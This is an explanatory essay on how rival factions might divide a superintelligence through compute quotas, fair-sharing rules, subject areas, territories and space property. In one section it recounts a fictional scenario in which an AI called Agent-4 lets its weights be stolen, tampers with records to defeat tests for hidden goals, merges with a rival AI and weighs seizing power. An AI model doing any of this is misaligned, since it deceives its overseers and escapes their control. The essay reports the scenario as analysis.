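# Dividing a Superintelligence Among Rival Factions: Shares, Territories and the Right to Leave

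## What there is to divide in a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of copies of one, that is far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built one yet, but several AI companies are trying, and some researchers have drafted plans for one that several governments would own together. The parties whose orders a system follows are its principals, a term economists use for anyone who delegates work to an agent. Principals who disagree about what the system should do fall into factions, each made up of one or more principals. Factions that cannot settle their disagreement could still agree on a partition, in which they divide the system, or the things it controls, and each decides alone within its own part.

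One such plan, set out in the research group Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), could easily lead to a quarrel. The project would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can, and then go on to superintelligence. Votes would follow equity, of which the United States would hold 52% and eight other founding countries 15% between them. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States would win those votes even if all eight other founders opposed it. Major decisions, such as what values the system should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States alone, or any four founders, could block them.

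A better voting rule would not remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes, if it leaves nothing to chance, either lets one participant dictate the result or gives some participant reason to act strategically, based on guesses about what the others will do. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) met this obstacle in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, which models one machine that serves several people and has to learn what each of them wants. They had the people work for themselves first, so that the machine could infer their preferences from the work. A person could then mislead the machine only by giving up some reward. The method succeeds if people earn a large enough part of the total reward through their own efforts. A superintelligence is unlikely to meet that condition, because it would do nearly all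 the valuable work itself. The machine in the model also then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, and a faction that gets little of the sum has no particular reason to accept that.

Making a system obedient also doesn't settle whom it should obey. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats conflict among principals as a source of misalignment separate from badly specified objectives and from the principals' limited view of how the system works. A system could follow its instructions perfectly, with its workings fully visible, and still serve one group at the expense of another.

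### What a faction uses up and what it can copy

Factions could divide four things. The first is compute, the chips an AI runs on and the electricity that powers them. Compute limits how many copies of the system can run at once, and a faction that directs a fixed fraction of it holds a capacity share. The second is authority over subjects, so that one faction gives the orders on medicine and another on defence, without splitting the machine itself. The third is territory, a physical or simulated region where one faction's orders prevail, along with the energy and raw materials there. The fourth is the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model.

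Chips and land are rival goods and weights are not, and most disputes about partition come back to this difference. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. The economist Charles Jones gives a car, a computer and an atom of carbon as examples, and contrasts them with ideas, which any number of people can use at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips as having "finite throughput", meaning that while one actor is using a chip, nobody else can use that same computing power. Half the chips can run half as many copies of the model, but running even one copy takes the whole weights file. Dividing the weights between two factions therefore means making a second complete copy, and the same goes for know-how such as training methods.

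Forethought's plan would give the founding countries joint control of a single set of weights. It would encrypt the weights and give each country a part, if engineers can make that work. No country could run anything with its own part, and unlocking the weights would take the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

A second copy of a model costs almost nothing to make. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the computing power behind a scenario of very fast AI progress, includes a model with 10 trillion learned numbers. Compressed, it takes up about 5 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. A faction that took the drive could run a few copies on a small number of chips, but it would need more chips to get much work out of the model.

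Factions can also check a division of chips far more easily than a division of files. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates compute as easy to detect, measure and keep from others. It rates a trained model as hard to detect and measure, and moderately easy to keep from others. Two factions could count each other's chips with some confidence, except for those in hidden data centres, but neither could ever be sure how many copies of a file the other had made. But whoever holds a chip tends to control it, since they can cut its power or its network connection. Under Forethought's plan, half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in case the Americans tried to take over the data centres.

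### A million copies, split 60 to 40

Suppose a system runs 1,000,000 working copies and two factions split its compute 60/40, each taking a complete copy of the weights. A million copies is plausible. AI 2027 projects an average of 600,000 copies doing research at the stage when its scenario reaches superintelligence, using about 6% of one company's compute.

After the split, one faction runs 600,000 copies and the other 400,000, and every copy reasons exactly as well as before. The smaller faction can even make its copies faster than its rival's by running fewer of them. On 1,000 of the specialised chips that AI 2027 forecasts, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens (fragments of words) a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output to about a fifteenth.

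How much the missing copies matter depends on the work. They matter surprisingly little where many copies attempt the same problem and only the best answer counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, set AI agents to 12 long tasks, from formal proofs to code for graphics chips, on which a program could score every attempt. Fifty agents working independently achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. The reason is mostly statistical. If single attempts have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will score about

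μ + σ√(2 ln N)

and the logarithm of N grows very slowly. With one attempt per copy, the faction with 400,000 copies keeps about 97% of the gain that the undivided system got from making so many attempts. This stretches a formula that the researchers tested on about a hundred agents a very long way, and it assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that copies of one model make independent attempts, so the exact percentage deserves little trust. Wang and colleagues also found that teams of ten agents, sharing notes, kept improving for longer as numbers grew. A faction that organised its copies in teams would feel the loss somewhat more.

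Large projects are another matter. Engineers estimate how much faster a job gets when more workers share it with Amdahl's law, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) contains a version for AI agents:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/(N × E))

Here F is the fraction of the job that agents can do side by side, N is the number of agents, and E is their efficiency after coordination overhead. Because some steps have to wait for others, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − F), however many agents there are. If F is 80%, the limit is five, and both 400,000 copies and a million copies come very close to it. At this scale, having fewer copies slows a faction only on jobs, or parts of jobs, that divide almost completely. The last two rows of the table cover a project that would take the undivided system a year. In one row, all of the work can be divided among the copies. In the other, six of the twelve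 months go to something that more copies can't speed up, such as a clinical trial.

| | Undivided system | Faction with 60% | Faction with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copies | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Gain from the best of one attempt per copy | 5.26σ | 5.16σ | 5.08σ |
| Year-long project, all of it divisible | 12 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| Year-long project, half of it waiting | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months |

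Dividing the system can also duplicate research that both factions need. Jones (2019), following the economist Paul Romer, explains why ideas bring increasing returns. A firm that wants to double a factory's output builds a second factory, but it does not have to invent the product again. Likewise, an undivided system makes each discovery once for all its copies. A discovery that needs 100,000 copies for a month would take up 10% of the joint system's capacity. After a division, the same work would take up 17% of the larger faction's capacity or 25% of the smaller one's, and both would have to do it unless they shared their results.

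The factions would do better to define such a split in terms of compute rather than copies. Jason Li, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A given amount of compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A faction guaranteed only 400,000 copies would soon have much less than 40% of the total.

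Once both factions hold the weights, each depends on the other's guards to keep them secret and to preserve their joint monopoly. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) uses this warning as part of its argument for state involvement. If each custodian had a 5% risk of theft in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%. Either faction could also sell or publish the file without asking the other, and a later treaty between them could not take it back as it could chips or land. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, an AI's weights turn up on public download sites. The American authorities clear the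 major platforms, but any government with enough chips can run the AI from then on.

### How much stays in common

Forms of partition differ in how much the factions continue to share. They share the most under quotas inside a single machine, where they keep one set of weights, one set of data centres and one security staff, and divide only the right to give orders, by capacity share or by subject. If the two factions in the example had set such quotas at 60% and 40%, the numbers of copies and months would have been much the same, but no second copy of the weights would have left the building.

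Separate territories are a more divided arrangement. Each faction rules its own region, and a common enforcer, meaning an AI or institution that no faction commands alone, keeps each of them within its borders. The factions share the enforcer and its rules, and they may also share the weights, depending on whether each region runs its own system or uses a shared one. The most divided arrangement is full separation, where each faction has its own chips, weights and guards, and nothing binds them except the treaties they choose to keep.

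People who accept that the factions will go on disagreeing can take four positions:

- Keep one machine and ration it, so that each faction directs its own quota of compute or its own subjects. This would take many of the quarrels over orders off the table while a single set of guards still protected the weights.
- Give each faction a territory to run as it likes, with a common enforcer at the borders. The idea appeals most where factions hold incompatible views of a good society and no compromise policy would suit any of them.
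- Leave joint command in place but grant every faction an exit right, an agreed right to leave with a defined share, possibly including a copy of the weights. Even a faction that never used the right might get better treatment, because the others would know that it could go.
- Refuse any division and have the factions bargain over a single policy for a single system. Supporters of this position want to avoid the outcome of which Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gave an early warning, in which parties who cannot agree obtain separate machines that compete.

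### If the system does not obey

All four positions assume that the system does what its principals tell it. Many people in the field doubt that it would. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan from AI Futures Project, says humans are unlikely to keep effective control of superintelligent systems if companies keep racing to build them.

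If the AI does not obey the factions, splitting its copies between them may not divide it at all. The 600,000 copies on one side and the 400,000 on the other come from the same weights, so they would probably share whatever goals training had given them, and might cooperate across the border. Something similar happens in AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs. An American system called Agent-4, whose goals conflict with those of its makers, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, then merges with the leading Chinese AI into one entity of several hundred thousand copies. That entity later considers whether to seize power or make a deal with humans for a share of future resources, and the deal would make it another party to the division.

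If an AI might disobey, a separate system also becomes useful as a check on it. In the scenario, the US government gets Agent-4 and a rival company's AI to test each other for hidden goals, but the human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. Two factions that each took a copy of the same weights would have an even weaker check, because both copies would have the same hidden goals.

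## Sharing one machine by quotas and subject areas

The mildest way to divide a superintelligence is to keep it whole and give each faction a fixed share of its working time. This could help a minority a good deal. Under Forethought's plan for a joint project, the United States could outvote the eight other founders on every ordinary question. If the founders divided capacity in proportion to their votes, those eight countries, with 15% of the votes between them, would direct 150,000 of every million copies, and no majority could reassign those copies.

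Quotas would also prevent most arguments among the factions. Once they had agreed on the percentages, a faction could work on malaria or a new history of Byzantium without anybody's permission. A bad bargain would be fairly easy to correct, because the factions could renegotiate the percentages without recovering any copies of the weights.

The factions would still have to agree on which uses of a quota to ban, such as designing weapons to use against each other, and on how much capacity to set aside for joint work on security and training the next model. If that joint work took 40% of the machine's capacity, a faction entitled to 40% of the rest would direct only 24% of the total.

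### What a quota needs

Somebody has to measure use in a unit that means the same thing for everyone. Tokens would be a poor choice. In a speech transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he expects people to buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity, but he also pointed out that the product may come from bigger or smaller models and involve more or less reasoning. An hour on a specified type of chip is a steadier unit, although the factions would have to revise it whenever better chips arrived.

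Each faction also needs to know that the others can't read its work or slow it down. Confidential computing partly addresses this by having a chip process data inside a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The think tank IFP recommends that American AI exporters use it, along with data centres on the customer's own soil, to address foreign governments' worries about sovereignty. But if the shared system's developers trained the next model on every faction's jobs, that model might still reveal one faction's secrets to another.

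If a faction isn't using all its capacity, the rest could be shared out by max-min fairness, the standard rule in computing. Everyone is entitled to an equal slice, and whatever one user doesn't want goes to those who do. If three users share a machine and one of them wants only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each. But people game sharing rules. The slides for the talk on *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), a study of sharing in data centres, describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for, say, 80% of the time. Some users ran programs that did nothing, to keep the figure up. A cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of processing step, and users who found one quota too small disguised that kind of work as the other. A faction would probably game the rules too if it thought that lending out its idle hours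 might reduce its quota at the next review.

If factions could resell their hours, one with little to do this year could sell to another with urgent work, and both would gain. But a rich faction could also buy everyone else's hours and control the whole machine. Short leases would carry less of this risk than permanent sales.

Finally, a quota system needs an operator to run the schedule, keep the accounts and repair the hardware. Most doubts about this form of division are about who that operator would be.

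### Sharing several resources at once

A percentage is simple when there is only one thing to share. Real jobs use processors, memory and network connections in different proportions, and a superintelligence's jobs would also compete for laboratories and robots. Ghodsi and colleagues designed dominant resource fairness for this problem. A user's dominant resource is the one of which it has the largest fraction, and that fraction is its dominant share:

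dominant share = the largest value, over all resources, of (amount the user has / total amount)

The rule equalises the users' dominant shares. Whenever the machine has room, it starts a task from the user with the smallest dominant share.

Their example is a machine with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. One user, whom we can call the archivists, runs tasks that each need 1 processor and 4 GB. The other, the codebreakers, runs tasks that each need 3 processors and 1 GB. An archivists' task uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so their dominant resource is memory. A codebreakers' task uses 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so their dominant resource is processors. If the archivists start first, their dominant share rises to 2/9. The codebreakers go next and reach 1/3. The archivists are now behind, so they start a second task and reach 4/9. The codebreakers' second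 task then takes them to 2/3, and the archivists' third takes them to 2/3 as well. All 9 processors are then busy, with the archivists running three tasks and the codebreakers two.

An equal split would give each side 4.5 processors and 9 GB. The archivists would run out of memory after 2.25 tasks, and the codebreakers would run out of processors after 1.5. Dominant resource fairness therefore lets each side do a third more work on the same machine. The last column of the table shows the result if the two sides start with equal halves and trade freely in a competitive market.

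| | Fixed halves | Dominant resource fairness | Free trade from equal halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archivists' tasks | 2.25 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Codebreakers' tasks | 1.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Processors in use (of 9) | 6.75 | 9 | 9 |
| Memory in use (of 18 GB) | 10.5 | 14 | 18 |

Ghodsi and colleagues showed that dominant resource fairness has several properties that rival factions would want. Every faction does at least as well as it would with a fixed equal slice. No faction would prefer another's bundle. With the codebreakers' 6 processors and 2 GB, for example, the archivists could run only half a task. And no faction can get more by lying about what its tasks need. Free trade uses the machine more fully but lacks this last property. If the codebreakers pretended that each task needed 2 GB, trading would bring them 1.8 tasks instead of 1.6, and the archivists would drop from 4.1 to 3.6. Under dominant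 resource fairness, the same lie would gain the codebreakers nothing. If they claimed 4 GB, memory would run out early and they would drop from 2 tasks to 1.8.

This also works for factions with unequal entitlements. If the archivists were entitled to 60% and the codebreakers to 40%, the operator could keep their dominant shares in a ratio of three to two, and each side would do 43% more work than under a fixed 60/40 split. Software for AI clusters already uses the basic rule. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes a version that counts graphics chips, which run most AI, alongside ordinary processors and memory.

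The guarantees assume that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and cares only about its own tasks. These assumptions suit colleagues better than enemies. A faction that wanted to hold its rival back might lie even if it then completed fewer of its own tasks. When the codebreakers claim 4 GB, the archivists lose a tenth of their tasks too. The rule limits the damage, since no lie by the codebreakers can push the archivists below the 2.25 tasks that a fixed half would give them.

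Enlarging the machine can leave a faction worse off. Suppose the operator doubles the memory to 36 GB but adds no processors. The archivists now get 4.5 tasks, and the codebreakers drop from 2 tasks to 1.5. The codebreakers lose a quarter of their work, so they have a good reason to vote against the purchase. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that no rule can prevent this while also guaranteeing everyone at least as much as an equal slice of the machine would provide and leaving no useful capacity idle. A shared superintelligence would grow constantly, so the factions would do well to agree in advance how to compensate anyone who loses by it.

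### Compute for everyone, compute for allies

The best-known quota proposal would give quotas to individuals. In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested replacing universal basic income with "universal basic compute". According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024), everybody would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, which did not yet exist. They could use it, resell it or, in an example that TechSpot quoted, donate it to cancer research. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman was open to a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, though he called the idea strange-sounding.

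He gave a figure that July in an interview with the podcaster Theo Von, proposing a trillion tokens for each of the world's eight billion people to trade, pool or sell, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. That is generous by present standards. OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), so a trillion would last that user about ten months.

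By 2026 Altman was talking about ownership more than use. Weeks, a critic of his plans, quotes him as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's policy proposals that April included a public wealth fund to give citizens a stake in growth from AI (Fortune, 2026). Altman has also proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to an American sovereign wealth fund. Prospect objects that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong reason not to regulate the companies aggressively.

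The difference between a dividend and a quota matters a lot to factions. A dividend makes its owner richer whatever the machine is doing, so it doesn't help people who object to what the machine does. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a classification of redistribution plans published by Epoch AI, ranks the plans by how much control they give individuals over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy gives them none. Universal basic income gives them a little, through their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. Sovereign wealth funds give them somewhat more, because the state votes as a shareholder on their behalf, and universal basic capital gives them more still, because they own the shares themselves. The plan that gives the most control has each citizen own physical equipment, with a device that lets the owner redirect it, shut it down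 or destroy it.

A compute allowance is hard to place on this scale. Its holder can decide what a portion of the machine does, which an ordinary shareholder can't, but the company still owns the chips and can stop them.

That weakness is central to the plot of the fictional scenario in which Agent-4's weights leak. To keep other governments from running Agent-4, the United States sets up a Sovereign Compute Fund, which offers them 15% of the country's AI compute. Countries that join can use the best American model, Elara-3, and adapt it to their needs. In return, they let American auditors inspect their large data centres for traces of Agent-4. The United States also opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors, but it does not promise access to later, more capable models.

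A number of countries accept, but more than a dozen refuse, including India, Brazil, Pakistan, Russia and Iran. They think that borrowed compute would leave them dependent on the United States, while a copy of Agent-4 on their own chips would be theirs. The closest American allies get seats on the committee that oversees the AI, with votes on certain high-stakes decisions, which is better than a quota. The countries that refused fare badly in the story, because Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals and betrays its hosts. The scenario is invented, so it can't show how governments would behave. But the refusal is believable, because a quota that lapses with the next model is worth little to a government that expects that model to matter most.

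### The Space Station's percentages

Governments have shared one expensive machine, the International Space Station, by percentages. Fifteen of them signed its governing agreement in 1998. Each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the modules it registers and over its own citizens aboard. Russia keeps full use of its segment. Elsewhere on the station, the European Space Agency has 51% of the research space in its Columbus laboratory, and Japan has the same share of its laboratory, Kibo. NASA gets 46.7% of each in return for services such as power and transport, and Canada, which built the robotic arm, gets 2.3%. These four partners also divide the astronauts' working time and other common resources: 76.6% for NASA, 12.8% for Japan, 8.3% for Europe and 2.3% for Canada. Partners may barter or sell what they don't need.

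The arrangement came under strain in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That July Yuri Borisov, the new head of the Russian space agency, announced that Russia would leave the project after 2024. But leaving was difficult because the station relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit, the Russian segment got much of its electricity from American solar panels, and Russia had no other station to go to. American astronauts and Russian cosmonauts kept flying in each other's spacecraft, and in April 2023 Russia committed to the project until 2028.

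So percentage rights can survive a bitter quarrel between the partners, at least when each side controls something the other needs. But the International Space Station is an easier test than a superintelligence would be, because a country that seized the station would gain only some laboratories and would have to do a lot of maintenance.

### Defence for one faction, health for another

The factions could instead divide the machine's work by subject, so that one gives all the orders on defence and another all the orders on health. This is attractive when they care about different things. Suppose one faction puts 80% of its concern into defence and 20% into health, while the other puts 30% into defence and 70% into health. If they tossed a coin over each subject, each could expect to get half of what it wanted. If each took the subject it cared about more, the first would get 80% of what it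 wanted and the second 70%.

A general-purpose system is hard to divide by subject area because it has no separate departments. Suppose the health faction asks for a vaccine against the next influenza pandemic. To design one in advance, the system has to work out which mutations would help the virus spread and escape immunity. A list of those mutations could also be used to make a weapon, so the defence faction claims the project. Granting the claim would let the defence faction decide who gets vaccines, but rejecting it would leave the list with its rival. The defence faction may then order research into keeping soldiers awake for a week, which the health faction will reasonably claim as medicine.

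Courts have long struggled with such boundaries. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states and leaves many other matters to the states. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court decided that this power covered wheat an Ohio farmer had grown for use on his own farm, because if many farmers did the same, it would affect the national market. By the same reasoning, a faction in charge of the economy could claim authority over almost any subject.

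AI makes subject areas even harder to separate, because outsiders can't easily tell what a computation is for. In one fictional scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the United States and China freeze some of their military AI programmes while commercial AI continues. Companies then find ways to improve a model with computing work that looks exactly like ordinary customer use. Governments can no longer tell civilian from military AI, and they end up restricting both.

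Subject areas would probably work better if they covered what the system may do rather than what it may think about. The factions can check who commands the drones or runs the hospitals much more easily than who has used the system to think about viruses. They could assign a few powers like these to one faction each and share the rest of the machine's time by quota.

### Whoever runs the machine

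Every arrangement so far depends on the operator, who controls the power supply, the schedule and the records. An operator that sides with one faction can quickly override every quota. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares a country that relies on AI it doesn't control to an air force that relies on borrowed aircraft carriers or foreign airfields, which it could lose when it needs them. It proposes measuring a country's AI sovereignty as the fraction of its computing capacity, and of its frontier models, that comes from sources under its own control. A faction whose only asset was a 40% quota on a machine run by its rival would score zero on both measures.

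In *The Moonshot*, Leicht writes that governments might conclude that if AI matters enough and America is unreliable enough, a country must own a frontier system or be at the mercy of those who do. He has criticized that conclusion and disputes its premises. Perhaps a country slightly behind the frontier could manage well enough or strike a tolerable deal with the United States. But he thinks the evidence for the worst case keeps growing.

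One reply is that a faction that left a shared machine might simply depend on a different supplier. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that one American company, Nvidia, supplies the graphics chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide. Sharing can also be safer. CNAS (2026) argues that a cloud spread over several countries can absorb shocks that a system in one jurisdiction cannot. These points have some force if the operator is careless or greedy, but little if it is hostile, because a faction whose supplier stops selling chips can still use the ones it has, while a faction cut off from a shared machine has none to use.

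Encryption through confidential computing could stop the operator from reading a faction's work, but it can't stop the operator from turning the machine off or giving the faction's hours to somebody else.

A more promising answer is to put the hardware where no operator can take all of it. Each faction could host a part of the machine in proportion to its quota, as the Space Station's partners each control their own modules. The factions could also fit the kill switches that Trammell and Ho describe, which would let a cheated faction shut down part of the machine as striking workers shut down a factory. Trammell and Ho also warn of "immense risks" in building ways to destroy critical infrastructure. AI Futures Project recommends a similar arrangement between countries, a deliberate regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". These threats work only if the operator can't disable the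 switches first, and an operator with a superintelligence would be unusually good at finding a way to do that.

The factions could also hand the machine to an operator that none of them commands, and have inspectors watch it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that inspection can replace trust. Under AI Futures Project's plan for verified limits on compute, he writes, the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, among other things. Quotas require the same trust, but they are easier to police than joint command, because a faction that is owed 400,000 chip-hours a day and receives 300,000 can measure the shortfall, while it has no comparable measure of whether an operator is quietly favouring one side in interpreting a joint policy.

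A faction can contest a broken quota only if it has time to act. If NASA stopped honouring Europe's 51% share of Columbus, Europe could protest, retaliate and bargain for years. An operator that took a superintelligence for itself might need only weeks to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, and after that no one could penalise it. A quota therefore protects its holder roughly to the extent that the holder could respond on the day it was broken. A faction with 40% of the chips inside its own borders could withhold them from the operator at once, while one with the same quota and no chips would have to hope that somebody else objected.

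## Giving each faction its own territory

A faction that keeps its chips inside its own borders can withhold them if the others cheat. Dividing territory also gives the faction control of the energy and raw materials it depends on. Its territory could be a part of the Earth, but most proposals would assign territory in space, which a superintelligence might make cheap to settle. By a rough estimate, the reachable universe contains 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, so an equal split would give each person alive about as much matter as two and a half Milky Ways.

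Supporters of separate territories like that the factions don't have to settle how everyone should live. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's plan for space, one participant says that people often used to fight wars over religion, and argues that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals.

### A certain half or an even chance of everything

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two equally strong factions racing to build the first AGI. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature, including the suffering in it. The animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat is worth nothing, the race is worth 50 to each on average. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that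 no large animal depends on. Tomasik supposes each side might value this deal at 60, in which case both should prefer it to the race.

Whether a faction should prefer a guaranteed share to a fight depends on how much it values additional resources. The table compares an equal split with a fight that either side could win, with the whole prize valued at 1.

| How the faction values resources | A certain half | An even chance of everything | The same chance, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize |
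|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| As the square root of the amount | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| As the square of the amount | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

A faction that values resources in proportion to their amount is indifferent between a guaranteed half and an even chance of everything, until it counts the losses from fighting. A faction that values resources by their square root satisfies its most important wishes first and cares less and less about the rest. Even if fighting caused no losses, it would accept a guaranteed quarter over an even chance of everything, so two such factions could each take a quarter and have half the prize left to bargain over. A faction that values resources by their square thinks, for example, that a happy brain of twice the size is four times as valuable. It would want at least 71% guaranteed, so two such factions could never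 agree on a split. Tomasik thinks factions of this kind are rare.

The shares need not be equal. A faction won't accept less than it could expect from fighting, so stronger factions get more, and Tomasik sees no way to avoid this. In one of his examples, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. A standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, produces a deal worth 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists. But a faction that is almost sure to win has little reason to share. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that questions whether property rights will survive superintelligence, suggests that the head of an AI company might much prefer ruling everything to being a trillionaire, and would have to buy off far fewer people than the total number of property owners.

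This arithmetic supports any settlement, including one without separate territories. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists agree on a single policy for all of wild nature. He thinks factions in space could likewise spread one compromise everywhere, or each could take a region. Spreading the same compromise everywhere would stop anyone from cheating by settling more than a fair share. Either way, he thinks agreement would be easiest before the first self-replicating probes leave. Territory works better when the factions can't find a compromise that both would value at close to 60, because dividing space requires them to agree only on the borders and a few common rules.

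### A simulated universe for each person

The most extreme version treats every person as a faction. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) splits aligning AI with humanity into three steps: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks the second step is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he proposes skipping it.

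Under Yampolskiy's scheme, a superintelligence would learn one person's values, create a simulated world to suit those values, and keep adjusting it as the person changed. People could enter as software copies of their minds, or robots could look after their bodies while they experienced the simulation. The other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness, so a person could play a king or a slave without anyone else suffering. People could also undo choices they regretted and visit each other's worlds. Two people could share a world, but it would suit each of them less than a world of their own, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option.

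Under this scheme, the factions would only have to settle who controls the physical computers. Yampolskiy would leave those to another superintelligence, which would allocate resources among the simulated worlds, and he lists this as an unsolved problem. He also worries that people who want to stop others from living as they choose might sabotage the system. He argues that the scheme is strictly better than a compromise for anybody who doesn't want others to be worse served. That seems too strong, because a parent may want their actual children to be happy, and a conservationist may want an actual forest to survive, and even a perfect simulation wouldn't give them that.

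### Nearby space and distant space

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on how humanity might divide the cosmos, relies on people wanting different parts of it. People with ordinary values, such as wanting to raise children and go to parties, need only a modest amount of space near Earth. People with expansive values, such as wanting to maximise the total wellbeing in the universe, can use any amount of matter anywhere.

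The essay therefore imagines nested shells around the Earth. In the innermost one, people still drive to work and go out at weekends, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. People further out live for centuries, those beyond them have mechanical bodies, and those further still live in simulations. The outermost shell holds whatever arrangement of matter the best moral theory recommends, which might not include any people.

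In the essay's example, the ordinary faction values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the expansive faction does the reverse. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the ordinary faction takes everything nearby and the expansive faction takes everything distant, each gets 100, or 99% of the maximum.

But the essay puts the likelihood of such a future at only about 5%. The estimate is the product of four premises, each with rough odds:

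- Resources go to whoever values them most, whether through markets, bargaining, war or the decision of a single ruler (75%).
- Ordinary and expansive values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%).
- They still want different resources at that point (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

The third premise could fail if somebody who wants a comfortable life told an AI to make as much money as possible, because the AI would then have a use for distant galaxies. People who care about status might also want galaxies, to outrank their neighbours. According to the essay, though, status depends more on price than on size, and space near Earth would be far more expensive. One reader objects to the first premise, arguing that a war would probably leave the winner with everything.

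The trade also fails when both sides want the same nearby thing. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if somebody destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Giving either group a few billion distant galaxies is unlikely to make up for that loss. Distance also doesn't help people who care what happens in every territory, such as those who could not tolerate cruelty anywhere.

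### Tickets to the galaxies

In the AI 2040 plan, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and then divides space through property rights. The superintelligences first answer whatever philosophical questions they can and advise governments on the future of space. Everyone then receives a ticket to space resources, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. One option in the plan is to release the resources in stages, with 10% at the start, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. Another is to reserve a tenth for people who behaved altruistically.

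Owners can trade their claims, though perhaps only after a waiting period. A person who cares only about life on Earth can make the near-far trade by selling a distant galaxy to somebody with plans for it. Owners run their regions as they like, subject to a few universal rules such as bans on slavery and torture. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that the plan also suggests sending an AI with every colony to stop the colony from seizing other people's space.

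Most readers of the scenario may have missed all this. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says the team moved the material on space out of the main text because they worried about putting off policymakers in Washington with a discussion of which type of auction decides who gets how many galaxies.

The price of a galaxy is hard to guess. If all the reachable galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, each would sell for about $25,000. If they sold for almost nothing, whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and cancel the sales.

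### How many people should own space

Dividing space among five factions is very different from dividing it among five million people. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that there should be 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders after an intelligence explosion if the aim is a future close to the best possible one. That estimate depends largely on the near-far trade.

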